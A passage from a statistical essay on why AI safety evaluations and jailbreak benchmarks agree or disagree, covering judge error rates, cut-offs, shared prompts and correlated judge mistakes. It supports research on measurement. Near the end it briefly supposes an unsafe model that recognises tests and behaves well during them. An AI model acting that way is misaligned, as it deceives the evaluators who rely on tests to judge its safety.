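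Even good judges have a similar problem when harm is rare. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02, actual harm rates of 0.1% and 1% are measured as 2.1% and 2.9%, and most of the flagged cases are false positives.

Counting a request as harmful if any one of many tries is flagged makes this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model given 50 tries per request would have a reported harm rate of 39.5%.

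A judge's TPR and FPR depend on what it is judging. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier report that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Validating a judge on one model and one topic therefore doesn't establish its error rates on others.

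### Where the cut-off falls

Many judges give a graded score, and the evaluator then picks a cut-off. StrongREJECT, one of the benchmarks from the earlier comparison of five, is a good example. Its judge gives a refusal a score of zero. For any other response, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the two ratings become a single score between 0 and 1:

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

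Some researchers count a response as harmful if its score is above 0.5. A response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as harmless. One extra point on either rating raises the score to 0.625, and the response counts as harmful. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure, which pushes borderline responses above 0.5.

When an evaluator moves the cut-off, the harm rate changes by exactly the share of responses that score between the old cut-off and the new one. The change can be large if many responses score in the middle of the range, but it is small if most score near 0 or 1. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows both cases with a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness before a model answers them. The share of blatantly harmful prompts that got through stayed near zero over a wide range of cut-offs, while the share for a set of harder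 cases depended much more on the cut-off.

Evaluators who use a middle label, such as "ambiguous", must also decide how to count it. Suppose 20% of model A's responses are harmful and none are ambiguous, while 10% of model B's are harmful and 30% are ambiguous. B looks safer than A if ambiguous responses count as harmless (10% against 20%), but less safe if each counts as half a harmful response (25% against 20%). If each counts as a third, the models tie. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small language models on five benchmark suites and found many ambiguous labels. The models' ranking changed substantially depending on how ambiguous responses were treated.

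A cut-off can also create agreement, since the person who chooses it can usually see its effect. Suppose a team finds that cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give harm rates of 27%, 20% and 14%, and a respected benchmark has already produced a rate of 20% for the same model. The team may well choose 0.5 because the result seems sensible. Even if the team acts in good faith, the new evaluation no longer provides independent support for the old figure. It is hard to know how often this happens, because papers rarely report rejected cut-offs.

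It is better to tune the judge's cut-off to human labels of individual responses, because the team can then notice the judge's errors. Matching the overall rate is a much weaker test, because a judge can produce exactly the right percentage while flagging the wrong responses.

Some cut-offs shift with the data. In one of the suites that Shaik and colleagues used, the judge gives a probability of harm rather than one of three labels. To make this suite comparable with the others, they used a statistical method that places the boundaries where each model's scores divide most naturally. This is a reasonable way to create labels, but it gives each model its own cut-offs. If one model's scores were all 0.1 higher than another's, its boundaries would also be 0.1 higher, and both models would get the same harm rate.

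Finally, rates agree when almost every response is easy to judge. In a sample from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, about 94% of responses were plainly safe (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). The judges disagreed mainly about the remaining 6%. If they all accept the plainly safe responses, their harm rates can't differ by more than about six points, however badly they disagree about the difficult cases. The same problem arises in tests that nearly every response fails.

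### What happens when researchers swap the judge

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three procedures. The mean attack success rate was 68.3% with a keyword rule that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, 20.0% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 26.8% with a model judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions.

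The 48-point gap reflects how responses were selected as well as how they were judged. Several attacks produced more than one response per request, and each procedure handled them differently. The keyword rule counted a success if any response passed. A separate scoring model picked the response that went to the classifier, and the model judge scored all the responses and kept the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues say their records don't fully specify which responses each procedure received, and they don't claim the gap is statistically significant.

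The two lower averages, from the classifier and the model judge, are only 6.8 points apart because large disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. For one kind of attack, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases and the model judge counted 56. For another, the classifier counted 94 and the model judge counted 4.

In the same data, all three procedures gave a rate of zero when one of the models, Llama 2, answered each of the 50 requests once, with no attack. When it answered each request 100 times and one success was enough to count the request as a success, the rates were 100% for the keyword rule, 80% for the classifier and 50% for the model judge. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. The procedures had agreed on zero only because almost none of the single answers could be scored differently.

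A cleaner test gives every evaluator the same responses. In September 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. Five of the six rely on a general-purpose model, and Mu used the same model for all five, so the differences between them come from their instructions and scoring rules. On a set of 400 responses, JADES was the most accurate at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

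The other set has 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and the human labellers found 73 harmful, or 22.1%. Mu reports accuracy and error rates rather than harm rates, but it is possible to work back from them to the counts:

| Judge | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

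The three rates are within 2.5 points of one another and fairly close to the human figure, which is evidence that different judging methods can agree. But similar rates don't mean the methods are equally accurate. JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes as JADES and still came within 2.5 points of it, because most of its false alarms offset harmful responses it had missed.

Mu's study has limits too. Both of its labelled sets are in English. The JADES team created one, and the team behind another of the evaluators created the other, so the labels may reflect those teams' ideas of harm. In the set of 400, labellers could also call a response partly successful, and Mu counted those responses as harmful. Counting only full successes would have lowered the human rate that serves as the standard.

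*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right between 45% and 58% of the time, depending on which model wrote the responses, compared with 88.3% in Mu's larger set.

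Moving the cut-off did not help, because no cut-off can separate harmful responses from harmless ones if the judge can't rank them by harmfulness. The usual measure of this ranking ability is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. For one judge on one model's responses, it was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

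The results from Schwinn and colleagues differ from Mu's partly because they had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, to avoid paying for labels on thousands of obvious refusals. This removed most of the easy cases, so their accuracy figures describe how judges handle doubtful responses under attack and shouldn't be applied to ordinary tests. But doubtful responses determine how far apart two harm rates will be.

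They also found that agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign that the judges were right. For several of the requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

Even a single judge can give very different harm rates depending on how its instructions are written. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One model used each version to judge the same responses from six systems, including a copy of itself, to 400 requests. The harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5%. Versions with the same structure and style but different phrasing gave rates up to 20 percentage points apart. The study had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

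In Messing's sample of 141 AILuminate responses and three judges, the wording of the judge's instructions on its own explained less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge and its interactions explained 73%. But wording affected different judges in different ways, and that interaction accounted for 12.4%. When a change in wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the effects mostly cancel out in the average across judges, but they remain in an evaluation that uses only one judge.

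### How far apart rates should be

These experiments give a rough estimate of the spread that method alone should cause. In Zhang's study, four of the six systems had average harm rates between about 10 and 26%. Across the twelve versions of the instructions, the standard deviation of these four systems' rates was between 4.8 and 8.8 percentage points. This spread comes from wording alone, since the judge, the definition and the responses stayed the same.

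Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the scoring methods of five benchmarks to each benchmark's prompts, across 13 models. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points when they changed only the scoring method and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. They treat the difference as only suggestive because their sample was small. Results from the steadiest scoring method, which requires specific harmful details, still varied by 5.6 points across sets of prompts.

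Three of the 13 models had deliberately weakened safety training, which probably increased the spread. Five percentage points therefore seems a cautious figure for evaluations that use different prompts and judges and find rates near 20%, though ten would be easy to defend.

We can now apply the second standard from the start, which asks whether results vary less than their known differences in method would lead us to expect. The table below uses the two example sets, each with six evaluations of 200 test cases. It shows how likely a spread as small as theirs would be if method added a given amount of variation to sampling error:

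| Standard deviation from method | Expected total | Rates of 16, 18, 19, 20, 23, 24% | Rates of 19, 19.5, 20, 20, 20.5, 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.8 points | 67% | 1 in 380 |
| 2 points | 3.5 points | 43% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 points | 5.7 points | 8% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 points | 10.4 points | 0.5% | 1 in 230,000 |

The calculation assumes that method effects are normally distributed and independent, but they would not be independent if several evaluations used the same judge. The exact odds in the last column are therefore not very reliable, though the pattern is clear. The set ranging from 16 to 24% easily passed the test that allowed only for chance. If six different methods produced it, the results look somewhat too similar for method effects of 5 points and very similar for effects of 10.

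The set with a range of two points looks odd in every row, and larger samples would not change that. With 2,000 test cases per evaluation, sampling error alone would often produce a range that small, as the previous section showed. But if differences in method add even 5 points of variation, the probability of such a small range is still only about 1 in 7,000. More test cases reduce the sampling error but not the differences in method.

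When six evaluations with different prompts, judges and cut-offs all produce results within two points of one another, something must have cancelled out or removed the effects of those differences. Chance could explain the agreement, but that is unlikely.

### Could a strong regularity survive?

One reply is that the model may behave so consistently that the method hardly matters. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one both show that boiling water is hotter than ice. Similarly, if a model is very safe or very unsafe, perhaps any reasonable test will show it.

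There is good evidence that the safest and least safe systems tend to keep their places when the method of measurement changes. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3 was the least safe system and MiniMax M2 the safest in almost every comparison, while the systems in between often changed places. Khan and Hadfield-Menell similarly found that Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest of 13 models however they combined prompts and scoring methods, and that two of the models with weakened safety training stayed among the four least safe. Rates close to zero barely moved, with GPT-4.1's varying by only 2.1 points across Zhang's twelve versions.

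But a model's harm rate can change even when its ranking doesn't. DeepSeek V3 kept its place while its harm rate nearly tripled. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers rank temperatures in the same order but show 100 and 212 for the same boiling water. A strong regularity can therefore explain why six evaluations all rate a model unsafe, but not why they all give a figure of 20%.

Rankings are not always stable across benchmarks either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and four random rankings average 0.25. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models. Two of its measures had a strong negative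 correlation (−0.64) in an early sample of seven models but almost none (+0.02) in the full set, so an apparent pattern in a small set of safety results can easily be an accident.

Trends in harm rates seem to depend less on the choice of test prompts than the levels do. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked a small Llama model through extra training on harmless material, such as maths problems. On all four sets of test prompts, the model's harm rate generally fell during training. But whether the trained model ended up safer than the original depended on the set. After the maths training, its harm rate was well below the original's on one set and above it on another.

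The rate itself can be consistent across judges if nearly every response is clear-cut. If a model fully complies with some requests and flatly refuses the rest, every competent judge would report the same rate, wherever they set the cut-off. Mu's three judges came fairly close to this, but they were all judging the same set of responses. With different prompts, the rate also depends on the proportion of requests that the model complies with, which is up to the people who write the test. Six teams with six sets of prompts would all get 20% only if each set included about the same proportion of these requests, and the model's consistency can't explain why each set would.

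Average rates can also stay steady when individual models' behaviour changes. Gringras tested six models directly and with three kinds of scaffold (software that organises how a model works through a task). On the sycophancy test, the average share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.8% with direct questions and 34.5% across all four set-ups. But with one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's share fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

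Evaluators who have kept the model's responses can test whether the regularity is in the model's behaviour. They can swap the judges, score everything again and see whether the rates still agree. If it is, the agreement should survive the swap. The near-match between JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, described earlier, disappeared when the judges were swapped.

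## Shared prompts, judges and models: why evaluations are not independent

The calculations so far mostly assumed that each evaluation had its own test cases and that its errors were unrelated to those of other evaluations. Both assumptions are often false for safety evaluations, because the people who build them reuse one another's prompts, judges, models and software. This reuse can make harm rates agree in two ways, only one of which gives an unusually low Q.

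### What evaluations have in common

Reusing prompts is normal and increasingly common. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language model safety. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 reused material from older datasets, and 10 of those contained no new material. In 2023, 10 of 43 reused older material. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the field is maturing, which is fair, since there is little point in rewriting good prompts.

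Much of the copying goes back to a few well-known sources. One is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model. The 100 requests in *JailbreakBench* (2024) include 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 10% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come from AdvBench and another 10% from the collection behind ForbiddenQuestions. Three of the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared are therefore linked by common sources. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) started from ten earlier datasets and added newly written requests only where a category had too few.

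People who merge prompt sets usually look for duplicates. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combined seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and removed prompts whose wording overlapped heavily. This catches lightly edited copies but can miss completely rephrased requests. A reader who averages these benchmarks' published harm rates can't remove any duplicates.

Evaluations also share judges. Three of the five scoring methods in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Some teams share a judge on purpose, as when *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) replaced StrongREJECT's usual judge with the one it used elsewhere to make results comparable across benchmarks. That is sensible, but any mistake the judge tends to make then affects every benchmark it scores.

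Two evaluations can seem to use unrelated judges even when one judge was trained on the other's labels. StrongREJECT, for example, comes with two judges. One is a large model given written instructions, and the other is a smaller model that researchers can run on their own computers. Souly and colleagues trained the smaller model on about 15,000 responses that the large one had labelled.

The models under test are often related as well. Nine of the 13 in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study are modified versions of other models, so they may have inherited the same refusal behavior. Models are also used to build the tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chose its attack settings by trying them on three open models. One attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and that model was also one of the systems tested. The benchmark plans to screen for such overlaps in its next version.

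There is less evidence about shared software. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes GuardBench, a library that brings together 40 safety datasets. A fault in such a library, perhaps a setting that cuts responses off before the harmful part, could affect every result produced with it. But shared code can also make evaluations less alike than they appear. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that 61% of safety benchmark repositories need changes before they will run. If two teams make different changes, they can report results under the same benchmark name after running different tests.

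### A shared bias and a shared sample

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 15% and six evaluations use the same judge, which adds five percentage points to each result. They will all report about 20%. Six different judges would have made errors of different sizes, which would have spread the rates out. With one judge, this heterogeneity disappears. But if each evaluation has its own test cases, the sampling error remains in full, so Q averages 5, as expected from chance alone. The left-tail test therefore can't detect the judge's error, which makes the pooled estimate five points too high.

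Shared test cases have a different effect. If a team happens to pick unusually provocative prompts, its harm rate will be too high. If six teams use the same prompts, all six rates will be too high by a similar amount. Part of the sampling error is common to all six teams, so that part can't make their results differ.

To see how much this matters, suppose that k evaluations all have the same sampling variance s² (the square of the standard error), and that the sampling errors of any two have a correlation of r. We can split each error into a shared part c, with variance rs², and a separate part uᵢ, with variance (1 − r)s²:

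pᵢ = p + c + uᵢ

Here p is the true rate. The pooled estimate also contains c, so c cancels out when we subtract the pooled estimate from each result. Only the separate parts contribute to Q. The squared distances add up to (k − 1)(1 − r)s² on average, and dividing by s² gives

expected Q = (1 − r)(k − 1).

The shared part does not cancel out of the error in the pooled estimate itself. Averaging reduces the variance of the separate parts to (1 − r)s²/k but leaves rs² untouched, so the total is

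variance of the average = rs² + (1 − r)s²/k = s² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The usual formula gives the variance of the average of k evaluations as s²/k, which is too small by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r when their errors have correlation r. With six evaluations and r = 0.7, the true variance is 4.5 times the usual figure, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.1. Q should average 1.5 instead of 5.

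The table applies this to six evaluations with 200 test cases each and a pooled rate of 20%. The third column gives the probability that the six rates agree at least as closely as those in set A, which are all between 19% and 21%.

| Correlation r | Expected Q | Agreement as close as set A | Correct 95% interval | Effective number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1 in 380 | 17.7 to 22.3% | 6.0 |
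| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1 in 300 | 17.2 to 22.8% | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1 in 165 | 16.4 to 23.6% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 76 | 15.8 to 24.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1 in 24 | 15.2 to 24.8% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 14.7 to 25.3% | 1.1 |

As r rises, the results look more consistent, but the pooled figure becomes less certain. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report the interval in the first row whatever the value of r. If r were 0.9, Set A would be unremarkable, but the six evaluations together would provide hardly more information than one alone.

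The last column is the number of independent evaluations that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten evaluations with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

An ordinary Q doesn't rule out shared test cases, because real differences between the evaluations can add back the spread that sharing removes. For example, if r is 0.7 and the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, Q will again average 5. The estimate of tau would often be close to zero, and the set would look like six independent evaluations of the same quantity, even though they share test cases and their true rates differ.

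### How much correlation copied prompts cause

When two evaluations of one model share some test cases, and the rest are unrelated, the correlation between their sampling errors is roughly

r = φ × m / √(n₁n₂).

Here m is the number of shared cases, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two tests. The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no verdicts on the shared cases, and it is 1 if the verdicts always match.

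Suppose two teams run the same 200 prompts and each finds 40 harmful responses, 30 of them to the same prompts. They agree on a harmful verdict for 15% of the prompts, compared with an expected 4% if their verdicts were unrelated. Phi is (0.15 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.69, and r is the same because all the prompts are shared. The correlation can therefore be about 0.7 even when the teams disagree about a quarter of the responses that each counts as harmful.

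The copying among well-known benchmarks causes much less correlation than this. JailbreakBench shares at most 27 requests with HarmBench, which has 400, so r can be no higher than about 0.14, even if the verdicts always match. For AdvBench with either JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT, the limit is about 0.08. Correlations that low would make the usual standard error for six evaluations about a fifth too small. That is worth correcting, but they would hardly lower Q, so copied prompts in these benchmarks can't explain agreement as close as set A's.

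The problem is bigger when one evaluation uses a subset of another's prompts. If one uses 100 prompts from a benchmark and the other uses all 400, r can be as high as 0.5. Researchers also build several tests from the same requests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one test attaches 16 different texts to each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, for a total of 1,600 test cases. Another makes a series of 12 attempts at each of the same 100 requests, and one judge scores them all. We should expect results from two such tests to be correlated.

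Repeated requests within a test also affect the standard error. For a harm rate of 20%, 1,600 independent cases would give a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the outcome depended only on the underlying request, there would effectively be only 100 independent cases, and the standard error would be 4 percentage points. The true standard error is presumably between the two.

Repetition can also be accidental. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are requests for bomb-making instructions. If a model responds to all of them the same way, they act as a single case with 24 times the usual weight, and the variance of the harm rate is about twice what the formula gives. This tends to push AdvBench's result away from other benchmarks' results and raise Q. But if the other benchmarks also contain many bomb requests, all their rates will depend on how the model handles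 that subject, even if nobody copied a prompt. The formula for r misses this because it counts only literally shared cases, so the limits of 0.08 and 0.14 may be too low.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Using judges from different companies avoids a shared judge, but it helps only if those judges make different mistakes. There is good evidence that language models often make the same ones.

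*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

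Part of this agreement could come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which a comparison with random guessing doesn't account for. But they wouldn't explain why related models agreed more. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those links. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

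Models can come to share errors through their training data. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) examined how datasets for training language models inherit material from one another, including questions from published tests. One maths dataset had a 38% overlap with test material because of what it had inherited from other datasets. Models trained on related datasets may well have similar blind spots, and their training data may include the same test questions.

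Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence among nine judge models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

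All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine actual judges gave the same answer, that answer was right only 90.9% of the time.

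The design may exaggerate how often the judges erred together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and where the majority label is doubtful, nine sensible judges could all reject it for the same good reason and be counted as wrong. However, differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the gap between the simulation and the actual result. The panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges in all the tests, including one in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

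*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a very different task, checking product descriptions for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and instructions had an average error correlation of 0.36, making them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family helped more than changing the instructions, but a good deal of shared error remained. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one clearly outperformed each of its members.

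Safety judges probably have the same problem, but the evidence is thinner. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on the same responses to attacks and found that every pair was positively but only moderately correlated. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the figures from Kohli and *SynthAVE*, because two excellent judges would have highly correlated verdicts without sharing any mistakes. Separating shared mistakes from shared correct answers requires independent labels for the responses. When two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts are both wrong about a response, they must have given the same verdict, so their shared mistakes move their harm rates in the same direction.

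Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 other models. They measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and the judges decided which answers were correct without seeing the solutions. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with similarity. Some of that is because better models both score higher and resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

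In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If judges are similarly lenient about harm, evaluations that all use judges from one family could agree on a harm rate that is too low for that family's models. This is a guess, because Goel and colleagues tested factual answers. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem won't go away as judges improve.

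### Sharing does not guarantee agreement

Safety evaluations often disagree despite everything they share. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the three scoring methods that ran on GPT-4o-mini gave average unsafe rates of about 29, 35 and 45% for the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The methods' instructions and cut-offs differed enough to produce this 16-point gap.

How well benchmarks agree also depends on the kind of harm. In an analysis they call exploratory, Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched harm categories by name across their benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the 13 models. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, however, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other kinds of harm. A model's privacy ranking therefore had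 more to do with the benchmark than with privacy. Treating a benchmark's ten category scores as ten independent findings is the same mistake as counting six related evaluations as six independent ones.

Gringras found something similar with five models and four benchmarks. About 59% of the random variation came from individual models doing unusually well or badly on individual benchmarks. If overlap made scores on all safety benchmarks rise and fall together, this share would be small. But the four benchmarks covered different subjects, so we can infer little from this result about benchmarks that all contain similar harmful requests.

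Because related evaluations still disagree this often, overlap is a weak explanation for close agreement unless there is evidence that the particular evaluations overlap. If six evaluations agree within two points, it is worth checking whether they used the same prompts and responses. Using a language model as a judge in all six doesn't explain much by itself.

### Estimating the correlation

With item-level results, meaning the verdict on every test case, r is fairly easy to estimate. If two evaluations use the same prompts, r is the phi coefficient between their verdicts. If they share only some prompts, an analyst can combine all the prompts into one list, draw a random sample from it with replacement, and recalculate both harm rates from that sample, counting a shared prompt in both evaluations each time it is drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the correlation between the two rates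 is an estimate of r. Near-copies and requests on the same narrow subject should be drawn as a group, because otherwise the method treats them as unrelated.

This has to be done for each pair of evaluations. The formulas for Q and the effective number assume that every pair has the same correlation, but two evaluations may share most of their prompts while a third shares none. Multilevel models can handle evaluations that are grouped in this way. Estimating how far judges' errors overlap takes more work, because it also requires trusted human labels for the responses.

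Item-level safety data exists. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed results from six benchmarks, including the verdicts for 77 models on each of HarmBench's 400 items. But r can't be estimated from a single benchmark, because estimating it requires verdicts from at least two evaluations of the same model and a way to tell which items they share.

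Developers' own tests rarely make this possible. Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of 29 major model releases reported safety results, and 11 of those 16 used undisclosed proprietary data. Developers have a good reason to keep prompts private, since published ones can end up in training data, but outsiders then can't tell whether two companies' tests overlap. Goel and colleagues call for model outputs on individual items to be released alongside benchmark scores. Publishing a verdict and a coded identifier for each prompt would be enough to estimate r, provided every team gave the same prompt the same code.

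Without item-level data, it is safer to try several plausible values of r and see whether the conclusion holds than to estimate r from Q. For set A, the claim that the average harm rate is below 25% holds if r is 0.7, but not if it is 0.9. If correlation were the only reason its results agreed, set A's Q of 0.31 would imply that r is about 0.94. But with just six results, anything from about 0.62 to 0.98 would fit, and real differences between the evaluations would push the estimate down. A low Q can also have causes unrelated to shared test cases.

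## When close agreement points to a shared fault, and when it does not

The harm rates in set A, all between 19 and 21%, agree more closely than independent evaluations should. How likely they are to share a fault also depends on how common such faults are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sets of six evaluations share nearly all their test cases, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. About a third of those 50, or 17, would agree as closely as set A. Of the 950 independent sets, only one in 380 would, which makes two or three. About 87% of the sets that agree this closely would therefore have shared test cases. If only one set in 1,000 shared its test cases, the figure would be about 11%.

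This applies Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability (the probability before seeing the evidence) and updates it according to how well each explanation predicts the evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses the rule to show that if a rare hidden fault can make every test agree, additional agreement can eventually make a conclusion less likely to be true.

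### Too many witnesses

One of their examples is a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from six people, only one of whom is a suspect. In an experiment with a simulated crime, 52% of witnesses identified the culprit when present, but 80% still picked somebody when the culprit was absent. If those 80% chose at random, they would pick an innocent suspect in about 13% of all line-ups without the culprit.

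Gunn and colleagues then assume that the line-up is occasionally biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police drop hints. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect with a probability of 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 50%.

If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect, then falls to 59% after ten, so no number of unanimous witnesses can make us 95% sure. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at 99.7% after five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

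Because real witnesses are unreliable, ten of them would all identify a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 fair line-ups, but in 35% of biased ones. As more witnesses agree, bias becomes a much better explanation than guilt, and identifications from a biased line-up are no evidence of guilt.

### The same calculation for safety tests

Suppose a model has a 50% prior probability of being safe. A safe model passes each test with a probability of 0.9 and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.3, and the tests are otherwise independent. There is also a 5% chance that a common fault, such as a judge that never recognises harm, makes the model pass everything. After n tests, all passed, the probability that the model is safe is

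(0.95 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.10).

The numerator covers the two ways a safe model can pass every test, with and without the fault. The denominator adds the same two ways for an unsafe model. The prior probabilities are both 0.5, so they cancel. For five tests, 0.9⁵ is 0.590 and 0.3⁵ is 0.0024, so the result is 0.611/0.663, or 92%.

The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumed probability of the fault. The last column gives the probability that the fault is present, if it was 5% to begin with.

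| Tests passed, with no failures | Safe, if no fault is possible | Safe, 1% fault | Safe, 5% fault | Safe, 20% fault | Fault present (prior 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 8% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98% | 92% | 77% | 15% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 71% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% | 77% | 60% | 46% |

With a 5% fault probability, the probability that a model is safe peaks at about 92%, after four or five straight passes. A perfect record over 20 tests is weaker evidence of safety, because without the fault a safe model would achieve it only 12% of the time. A single failure would be reassuring, because it proves that the fault is absent. A model that passes nine tests out of ten has a 99.96% probability of being safe, compared with 88% for one that passes all ten.

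That last result depends heavily on what the fault does. In the table, a faulty set of tests passes a model more reliably than working tests pass a safe one. If the fault instead gave every model the same 90% chance of passing each test that a safe model has, one failure would prove nothing, and the probability of safety would level off at about 95% and never fall. The same would happen if safe models passed every working test, which is closer to the case of a recent model with a harm rate near zero.

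The outcome could also be worse than in the table. As the number of tests grows, the probability of safety approaches the share of faulty cases in which the model is safe, which was half in this example. If only an unsafe model could cause the fault, perhaps by recognising tests and behaving well in them, that share would be zero. If an unsafe model had a 5% chance of doing this, the probability of safety would be 71% after 20 passes and 9% after 50.

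### How much of the argument survives

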